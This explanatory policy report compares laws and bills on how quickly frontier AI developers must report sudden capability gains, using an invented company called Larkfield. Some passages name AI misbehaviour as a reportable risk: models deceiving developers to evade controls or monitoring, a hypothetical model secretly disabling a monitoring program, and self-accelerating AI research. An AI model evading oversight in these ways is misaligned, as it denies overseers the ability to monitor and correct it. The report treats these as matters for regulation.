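# Rapid notification of sudden AI capability gains: short deadlines and the definition of a major improvement

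## What is a capability notice, and how does it differ from other reports?

A capability notice is a report in which an AI developer tells a public authority that one of its systems has become much more capable. The developer must submit it within days, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The notice is meant to inform officials sooner than quarterly reports, which could arrive after a company has already built, tested and deployed a far stronger system.

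The duty would fall on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them by computing power, spending or revenue. Two problems make such a duty hard to write. Somebody has to define a capability jump, meaning a gain that is large relative to the recent trend or to the last level the company reported. The company also has to learn enough about the gain in a few days to write a useful report.

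### How a model gains capability, and who knows first

A frontier model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output. Regulators measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶. The developer then tunes the network on smaller sets of chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Tuning can make the model much better at particular kinds of work, such as programming.

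Other gains require no change to the weights. Engineers write scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code, search files, keep notes or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. They can also give the model more computing power when it is used, so that it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. The same weights may fail a task with a bare prompt and complete it a week later with better tools. Testers use the word "elicitation" for the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out the most a model can do. A capability gain therefore need not coincide with a training run, and the date a company discovers it depends partly on when somebody tested for it properly.

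The developer is normally the first to learn of a capability gain. Its staff test a model during and after training, but the public sees the model only after safety checks, further tuning and product work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Soon after that release, Mulani and Whittlestone wrote in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that they expected the lag to grow as companies adopted more checks before launch.

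During the lag, the company can use the model itself, which is called internal deployment. The most important use here is AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing further AI systems. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that such automation could let systems improve faster than developers can safely manage. The companies hold the evidence on whether that is happening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, made this a main argument for compulsory disclosure in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), since developers have commercial reasons to keep their internal deployments private.

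### One test result, three kinds of report

Larkfield, an invented developer, files a periodic report on fixed dates every quarter. It sent the last one on 15 April. On Monday 20 April, its testers give an unreleased model a research assignment that would take a skilled researcher a week: propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiments and write up the result. The model does all of it unaided, then completes most of a set of similar assignments. The previous model, which the April report covered, could manage about a day's work. Nobody has stolen anything, the model kept to its instructions and permissions, and the result is good news for Larkfield.

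An incident report covers something harmful or dangerous that has happened, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. Larkfield has had no incident, so it has no incident report to file. Its next periodic report is due on 15 July, 86 days after the test, and by then the model may have spent twelve weeks helping to build its successor. Even then, the form might not include the right question. If Larkfield had to file a capability notice within four business days of discovery, the authority would learn of the capability gain by Friday 24 April.

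Suppose a thief copies the weights in June. Larkfield must file an incident report at once, and that report is much more useful if officials already have the April notice, because they then understand what the thief has taken. Without the notice, they learn on the same day that the model exists and that someone has stolen it.

Drafters do not always separate capability notices from incident reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) does, listing evidence of dangerous capabilities as one item and "concrete harms and safety incidents", including near misses, as another. But under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, incidents would include any evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident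 Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Larkfield's successful Monday might well qualify. A bill's title is therefore a poor guide to which kind of report it requires, and a better test is whether the duty to report can arise when everything has gone to plan.

### The parts of a notification duty

A law requiring capability notices has to specify whom it covers. ARI used its own invented company to illustrate an advantage of tests based on computing power and money, which is that a firm's engineers and lawyers can apply them without waiting for an official's judgement. But if the law applies only to publicly released models, it won't cover Larkfield's model, even if it covers the company.

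The trigger is the event or finding that creates the duty to report. A numerical trigger might use a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon of Larkfield's model has risen from roughly a day to a week. A numerical trigger could also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. A trigger defined in words would probably borrow from materiality, the legal test of whether a fact is important enough that its holder must disclose it.

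The law could also require notice only when a company actually knows of a gain, when it reasonably believes there is one, or when it should have known. One Larkfield tester saw one impressive run on Monday morning. By Wednesday the team had repeated it, but an internal review might take another fortnight to rule out a leaked answer or a scoring fault. Requiring actual knowledge gives a company a reason to confirm results slowly, while requiring only reasonable belief leads to earlier notices but more mistaken ones.

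That choice determines when the reporting clock, the time allowed for the report, starts. A deadline four business days after Monday's run falls more than two weeks before one set four business days after the end of the review, so a short deadline with a vague starting point may still allow a long delay. When little is known early on, companies usually file a staged report, with a brief first notice followed by fuller ones as staff establish the facts. They can correct or withdraw a notice if needed. Larkfield's first notice might list only the model, the tasks it completed, the test conditions and the teams now using it, with the cause of the gain left for a later notice.

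Kolt and colleagues said that a government body receiving such reports should have the security to protect sensitive material, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. They suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might take the reports in their own fields. No agency is as obvious a recipient for reports of a gain in general research ability.

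Capability notices need to be confidential because a thief could use one to learn which model to steal. Kolt and colleagues propose that companies share details of how they train their models only with government. Information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. A company might send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some government agencies.

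Follow-up covers what the authority may do after receiving a notice, such as ask questions, demand records or test the model. Without these powers, a notice would only inform the authority. Penalties must cover late, false and missing reports without punishing honest mistakes. Kolt and colleagues paired sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting with safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report in good faith. They also noted that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

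### From training runs to capability gains

Early proposals tied reporting to stages of a model's development. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to send the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a voluntary "training run report" before training, periodically during it, and before and after release. They hoped for at least a month's warning before training and again before release. Each report would give test results and computing use. A team of three could have run the pilot. Companies would have reported a sudden capability gain between two of these stages only when the next report was due.

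The United States went further in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. He directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to provide continuing reports on their training activities, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order defined these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

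Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a first mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule to create a standing reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies that did not comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

| Part of the duty | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
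|---|---|
| Coverage | US persons and companies conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning either within six months; the bureau's estimate was between zero and 15 companies |
| Trigger | A fixed date in each quarter, for any company with such an activity |
| State of knowledge | The company's own activities and plans; no test of belief about capability |
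| Clock | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Recipient | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Contents | A short notification, then answers to the bureau's questions on training, security, weights, red-team results and other risks |
| Confidentiality | Protection under the Defense Production Act |
| Follow-up | 30 days to answer questions, 14 to correct an incomplete filing, 7 to clarify |
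| Penalty | Civil and criminal |

The bureau wanted the right information, including any test results on help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself. But the proposal's timing falls short of a capability notice. Larkfield would have told the bureau about its training run, perhaps months ahead, but the result of 20 April would not have triggered a reporting deadline. If the gain came from new scaffolding or a modest round of tuning, the company might have had no new activity to report, because the duty applied only to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, even though the bureau counted tuning as training. If Larkfield did have something to report on 15 July, the bureau would send its questions after that. If Larkfield received them the same day and took the full thirty days allowed, it would answer in mid-August, nearly four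 months after the test.

The bureau argued that quarterly dates were timely for the government and easy for companies to plan around, and it invited comments on the frequency and alternatives. It never finalised the rule. President Trump had revoked the underlying order by the end of January 2025.

Kolt and colleagues, a group from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, raised the question of timing while the order was still in force. They asked whether disclosure should follow the calendar, such as a set number of days before or after release, or a threshold of capability or risk. They noted that a threshold might be harder to define, but left the choice open. METR moved towards the second option in March 2025, when it recommended that developers notify the government once training runs pass set levels of computing or capability. It also argued that the later a company learns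 that its system has a dangerous capability, the longer that capability may remain unsecured, which is a reason for haste for the developer as much as for the state. METR also wanted developers to report how far their research is automated, for example through the ratio of their research spending on computing to their spending on labour.

By 2026, an ARI proposal had combined scheduled reports with a short deadline. It called for quarterly filings on research automation and an extra filing within four business days of a material change, a pairing taken from the rules for companies that sell securities to the public. Moran's bill has a seven-day limit. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that includes incident reporting, had not received a hearing by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). OpenAI accepts the general premise, and its *A blueprint for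 a federal framework* states that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving. In late October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered an ARI framework on AI's role in building new models.

None of this fully settles Larkfield's case. ARI's four-day filing depends on a material shift in the automation of research, and the company's lawyers could argue that a test result doesn't automate any research until someone uses the model.

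## Which existing laws and proposals would catch a sudden improvement?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not require a developer to report within days that an unreleased model has become much more capable. Their short deadlines start when something goes wrong. Officials learn of ordinary progress later, when a company passes a computing threshold, releases a product or reaches the end of a quarter. Two American proposals, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and ARI's blueprint, go further, but Larkfield's April result could still fall outside both.

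### Deadlines that start with an incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

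A covered developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law's text, which an archive of AI legislation reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

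- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

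A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A gain in ability fits none of these. Neither does the theft of weights alone, so the copying of Larkfield's model in June would not trigger California's reporting deadline until somebody was hurt. The legislature seems to have intended something broader, since its findings say that timely incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But the definitions it passed require a report only after those capabilities have contributed to an injury, a disaster or a deception.

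New York copied the four definitions almost word for word, along with much of that finding. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. This wording makes it much harder for a developer to argue, as one in California could, that it has not "discovered" an incident while its investigation continues. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger remains. A developer may amend its report as it learns more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty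 of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute. If SB 315's incident-reporting duty resembles theirs, it would not cover a harmless capability gain either.

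The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of the same duty. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps New York's 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief test, and sends the reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It drops the injury conditions, so theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if no one was harmed. Larkfield would therefore have to report the June theft within three days, but it would still have nothing to report in April.

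The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a well-developed system of staged reporting, but it covers accidents and attacks rather than capability gains. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the severity of the incident. Signatories have two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

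### What the quarterly summaries contain

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all provide for a second kind of report, which does cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The interval can be longer. A California developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, whereas New York and the FRONTIER Act require the authority to agree. The narrow content of the summaries is a bigger limitation. A summary covers the company's assessment of a risk, and that risk is defined as mass casualties or enormous damage that a model might cause in one of a few listed ways. Faster AI research is not on the list. Larkfield could reasonably conclude that a model that writes good training code creates no foreseeable risk of killing 50 people.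 Its next summary might then mention the model's new ability in a sentence or leave it out.

A company's own safety framework could catch more sudden improvements. California and New York require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they review assessment results before using a model extensively inside the company. If Larkfield has set a threshold for automated research, it should assess any model that crosses it, and the state should receive a summary of the assessment. But these laws let the company choose the threshold and do not require faster reporting when a model crosses it.

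The FRONTIER Act would also require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its review would cover internal use. It would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, or more often if it judged that the risks required it. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order. An attentive verifier might hear about Larkfield's model within weeks, but only if it asked at the right moment, and the 72-hour deadline would apply only once it had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

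### Duties tied to computing power and release

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that the model will meet it. In practice, the condition is the amount of computing used in training, which limits the rule's use as an early warning. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

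Companies plan their computing long before a large training run, so they can often send this notice before the run has finished. It therefore comes earlier than a capability notice but is much less informative, because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Companies also send it only once. If Larkfield passed 10²⁵ operations in the autumn and doubled the model's usefulness in April with new scaffolding, Article 52 would require nothing further. The Commission may also designate a model based on its capabilities, including after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, but someone outside the company has to know about those capabilities first.

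The American state laws also require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. All three define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, and they exclude access that is mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore run a model across its whole research department for months without deploying it in the legal sense. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification" likewise concerns significant changes in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature.

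The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. The Under Secretary would review the computing threshold every two years but could only raise it, even though better training methods may allow a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to match one that needed more. ARI instead proposes that the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

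The European Code comes closest to covering sudden improvements in its rules on Model Reports, in which signatories explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further tuning, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.

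The drawback is that a signatory has a "reasonable" time to complete the update, with no fixed number of days. If it is putting a deliberate change on the market, it must finish the update beforehand. It must also update the reports on its most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The first Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, so Larkfield's unreleased model would not yet have a report to update. The AI Act's preamble leaves some doubt about models that a company uses only internally, because it exempts certain purely internal uses but then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

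### Capabilities as reportable events

Moran's bill starts from a different list. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give a developer seven days to report "reportable activity" to the Secretary of Commerce, counted from the date when it knows or reasonably believes that the activity has occurred. Some of the categories are conventional incidents, such as theft of weights or attempts by a model to evade oversight. Another covers near misses that only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented. Three concern what a model can do:

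- capabilities that could materially enable or speed up offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI;
- capabilities that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them.

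Each also has a condition about serious consequences for national security or public safety, but none requires that anyone has been harmed or that the model has disobeyed.

Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it, so it matters how the bill treats test results. The bill excludes some behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this exclusion applies to the category on evading oversight, not to the capability categories. If testers deliberately push a model to find serious flaws in widely used software and it succeeds, the developer cannot dismiss the result as an artefact of the test.

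The research automation category has its own obstacle in the words "when unprompted", which the bill does not define. A literal reading would leave the category almost empty, because a language model ordinarily does nothing until somebody gives it an input. The phrase might instead mean that the model completed the work without coaching after the initial assignment, or that it took up AI research without anyone asking it to. Larkfield's model would meet the first of these tests, because it worked unaided from assignment to write-up, but not the second, because its testers asked for the research. Larkfield's duty to report could therefore depend on which meaning applies. The cyber and weapons categories contain no such words, so the bill is weaker on AI research than on either of those subjects.

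The bill also might not cover Larkfield's model. The duty applies to "covered models". Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write regulations that set capability or other thresholds and designate the models and developers above them. The bill does not limit coverage to released models, so Larkfield's could qualify on the day of the test if the regulations designate any model that passes a threshold. If Commerce instead designates models by name, it can't designate one whose existence the company has kept secret.

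The bill also has no baseline. Its test is whether a model can materially accelerate AI research, with no comparison to the previous model or the last report. Suppose Larkfield had reported in January that its older model sped up research by a useful amount. The April gain might then count as a new reportable activity with a new seven-day deadline, or only as additional information for a supplemental report, for which the bill sets no deadline. Commerce could settle this in its guidance. It could also create a category for capability jumps, because the bill lets the Secretary add other capabilities by regulation if they relate to serious harm.

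The bill would require companies to report in stages, starting with roughly when they discovered the capability and what they suspected about its implications. They would have to report faster if the danger were imminent or ongoing. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of such a report, and within 30 days of any other report. The bill exempts reports from public disclosure and limits their use against the company that files them. A company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

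### ARI's two filing speeds

ARI's blueprint, published in August 2026, models its quarterly filings on Form 10-Q under US securities law and its four-day filings on Form 8-K. It would cover developers that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The quarterly filing would give officials a baseline. In it, the company would report measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of its computing that goes to autonomous work in each of several categories of research. Estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced, would only supplement these measures. The company would also describe how closely people supervise the work, including the share of the AI's outputs that a human examines. If automation changed materially between filings, the company would have four business days from discovering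 the change to report the new measurements and any safeguards that the change had activated.

This scheme, unlike Moran's, is based on changes since the last report. But it measures how a company uses AI, and use and ability can change independently. Larkfield could double the share of its computing that runs without supervision by giving more routine jobs to its old model, and might owe a filing although no model had improved. If it kept a far stronger model confined to a test environment, the share of autonomous research would barely change.

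A less prominent part of the blueprint narrows that gap. ARI lists five risk areas, including automated AI research, that every developer's safety framework must cover. For each, the framework must state how the company tests for the risk, which results require a response and "at what point the developer notifies federal authorities". A framework could therefore require notice as soon as a model completed a week's research unaided, before anyone had put it to use. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could insist on a demanding notification point or accept a lax one. The blueprint does not specify a deadline for these notices.

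ARI also defines deployment to include use inside the company, unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The filings it proposes would be confidential, except for public summaries of material on safety, evaluation and oversight. The blueprint does not specify which agency should receive the filings. It has no legal force, and ARI says its view of any bill would depend on the wording.

| Instrument and status | What starts the duty | Clock | Recipient | Internal deployment |
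|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Large developers summarise risk assessments every three months or on another schedule they choose |
| New York RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services; suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Three-monthly summaries, or another agreed schedule |
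| EU AI Act, Article 52, in force | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or knowledge that a model will pass it | Two weeks | European Commission | Focus on models for the EU market; some doubt about purely internal use |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Focus on marketed models |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Material change that undermines the case for a model's safety | Reasonable time; before a deliberate change reaches the market | AI Office | First Model Report due at market release |
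| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Critical safety incident, with no injury needed for theft or loss of control | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement for the 24-hour report | Summaries at least every three months, or another agreed schedule |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Incidents, near misses, and cyber, weapons and AI research capabilities | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster for imminent danger | Secretary of Commerce | No requirement that the model be released |
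| ARI blueprint, proposed | End of quarter; material change in AI research automation | Quarterly; four business days from discovery | Federal regulator, not yet chosen | Covered expressly |

### Larkfield's April under each rule

Suppose all these instruments are in force and Larkfield is large enough for every one of them to apply. On Monday 20 April its unreleased model completes a week's research unaided, and by Wednesday the team has repeated the result.

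California, New York and the FRONTIER Act would require no notice that week. The next scheduled report would be due on 15 July, and would mention the model only if Larkfield's assessments of catastrophic risk did. In Europe, Larkfield would have sent its Article 52 notice months earlier, when it knew how much computing the training run would use. Its first Model Report would be due only when it launched the model in Europe, which might be six months later or never.

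Moran's bill could require Larkfield to report in April. The report would be due on Monday 27 April if Monday's run was enough for a reasonable belief, or on 29 April if reasonable belief required Wednesday's repetition. Larkfield might claim that it did not form that belief until its internal review ended a fortnight later, which would move the deadline to 13 May, but that would be hard to defend after it had repeated the result. All these dates depend on three assumptions, each of which lawyers could contest: that Commerce's thresholds covered the model, that "unprompted" did not exclude an assigned task, and that Larkfield saw serious implications for security or safety.

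ARI's four-day filing would be due on Friday 24 April if the test result itself counted as a material shift. On a narrower reading, the four days could not start until the company used the model. Suppose Larkfield starts using it on 4 May and discovers on Friday 15 May that the share of research computing running autonomously has risen from a tenth to a third. The filing would then be due on Thursday 21 May, a month after the test but still almost eight weeks before the July report. A notification point in the company's framework might lead to earlier notice.

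The same case would be treated differently if the model secretly disabled a monitoring program during Monday's run because it slowed the experiments down. The testers were examining research skill, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply. If the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, Larkfield would have to report it to New York and the federal Under Secretary by Thursday 23 April and to California by 5 May. Moran's bill would require a report by 27 April under its category for evading oversight, with no dispute over the word "unprompted". Several authorities would learn of the disabled monitor within days, but might not learn of the model's research ability, which is the same in both versions, until July.

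### Which of these could become law

The federal bills had little time left at the beginning of December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current session and must be reintroduced. Obernolte began with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, but he and Trahan split it into separate bills because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it whole. Saxena reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might reach the floor in December.

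Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and party leaders had yet to decide how to organise their work on AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry in the dozens.

Most other recent federal proposals rely on measures other than rapid notification. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Two days later, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns the ability to shut down the most powerful systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports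 that the White House and the companies were meanwhile discussing voluntary standards for new releases. Testing before release could reveal a large gain to officials, but often only after the company had been using the model internally for some time.

New York may offer the quickest way to make capability notices binding. The RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services write regulations, and the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could try to add a short deadline for reporting capability gains without a new statute, although companies might challenge a rule that went so far beyond incident reporting.

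If the FRONTIER Act passed as drafted, it could stop New York from requiring a capability notice, and the bill contains no such requirement of its own. Trahan's office says the bill would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and that this clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. California's law already allows a milder arrangement, in which the state may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, according to the codified section published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The federal bill would, however, improve on California's incident deadline and cover thefts that California's law leaves out.

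## How much can AI capability change between two quarterly reports?

By the estimates researchers used in 2026, the length of the tasks that the best AI models can complete grows by 40 to 100 per cent in a typical quarter. Scores on a single test can rise much faster. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, doubled in six weeks in the summer of 2026. Whether quarterly reports are frequent enough depends on how steadily gains arrive and how much AI systems have begun to speed up their own development.

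### The wait for the next report

A quarter lasts about 91 days. If a company is equally likely to discover a capability gain on any of those days, the quarter will end about 45 days after the discovery on average. The company then has time to prepare its report. Large American public companies have 40 days to file Form 10-Q, the securities report on which ARI modelled its quarterly AI filings. If AI developers had the same 40 days, officials would learn of a gain about 85 days after its discovery on average, or 131 days if the company discovered it on the first day of the quarter. Commerce's 2024 proposal allowed only 15 days, which would reduce the average to about 60 days.

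A deadline of four business days gives a company four calendar days to report a discovery made on a Monday, and six days for one made on any other weekday, because a weekend intervenes. Officials would learn of a discovery about 40 days sooner on average than if companies filed quarterly reports on the day the quarter ended, and about 80 days sooner than if companies took 40 days to file. A legislature could gain up to 40 of those 80 days just by shortening the filing period, without having to define a capability jump.

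These averages assume that discoveries are spread evenly across the quarter. But companies choose when to run their main tests, and a company that wanted to keep a gain quiet could schedule them for the first week of a quarter.

### Growth during the wait

The time horizon is the simplest way to measure the change in those weeks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the best models' horizon at 50 per cent success, mostly on software tasks, had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Other estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives about four months.

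If something doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* days. The table applies this to the different waits.

| Doubling time | Whose estimate | 6 days (slowest four-business-day notice) | 45 days (average wait for quarter-end) | 91 days (full quarter) | 131 days (full quarter and 40-day filing period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 1.05 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
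| About four months | UK AI Security Institute; Anthropic | 1.03 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

A company whose best model could manage eight-hour tasks at one quarterly report might have a model that manages sixteen-hour tasks by the next, or only eleven-hour ones, depending on how fast this time horizon doubles. Policy writers have drawn different rates from the same METR results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) extrapolates from a doubling time of about three months, while *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress think tank, uses about seven. The faster rate describes recent models better, but it is based on a shorter period, and in March METR made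 a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A doubled horizon also doesn't make a model twice as useful, and the error bars for the strongest models have become very wide.

At any of these rates, Larkfield's April result is far more than a normal quarter's growth. Going from a day's work to a working week is a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings. That would take almost seven months at METR's faster rate and about fifteen at the slower one.

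Real companies' AI capabilities also improve in steps, because companies test and release one model at a time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such step. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it, and METR estimated its horizon at about twelve hours. Even the 89-day doubling time would have predicted only about nine hours, though METR's estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been almost no gain. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

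### An older dispute about sudden gains

Well before anyone proposed capability notices, researchers argued about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected tasks, including simple arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted those gains.

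Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparently sudden gains in ability often came from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-symbol answer and receives credit only if every symbol is right. If it gets each symbol right 80 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of its answers will be perfect. If its accuracy on each symbol rises to 95 per cent, 60 per cent will be perfect, so a modest improvement in accuracy looks like a leap in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same family of models improved smoothly. They also created artificial leaps in image models by scoring them harshly enough.

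This was a strong reply to the claim that nobody could see the gains coming. It is less reassuring for a government, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if the attacker gets only nine right. The company's own testers can see how many steps the model completes, so they may see a jump coming for months, while officials who hear only about finished attacks are taken by surprise.

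The dispute was mainly about what happens as models get larger. By 2026, companies were also getting large gains in other ways, so recent results are a better guide to how much capability can change between two quarterly reports.

### Steady on average, uneven by field

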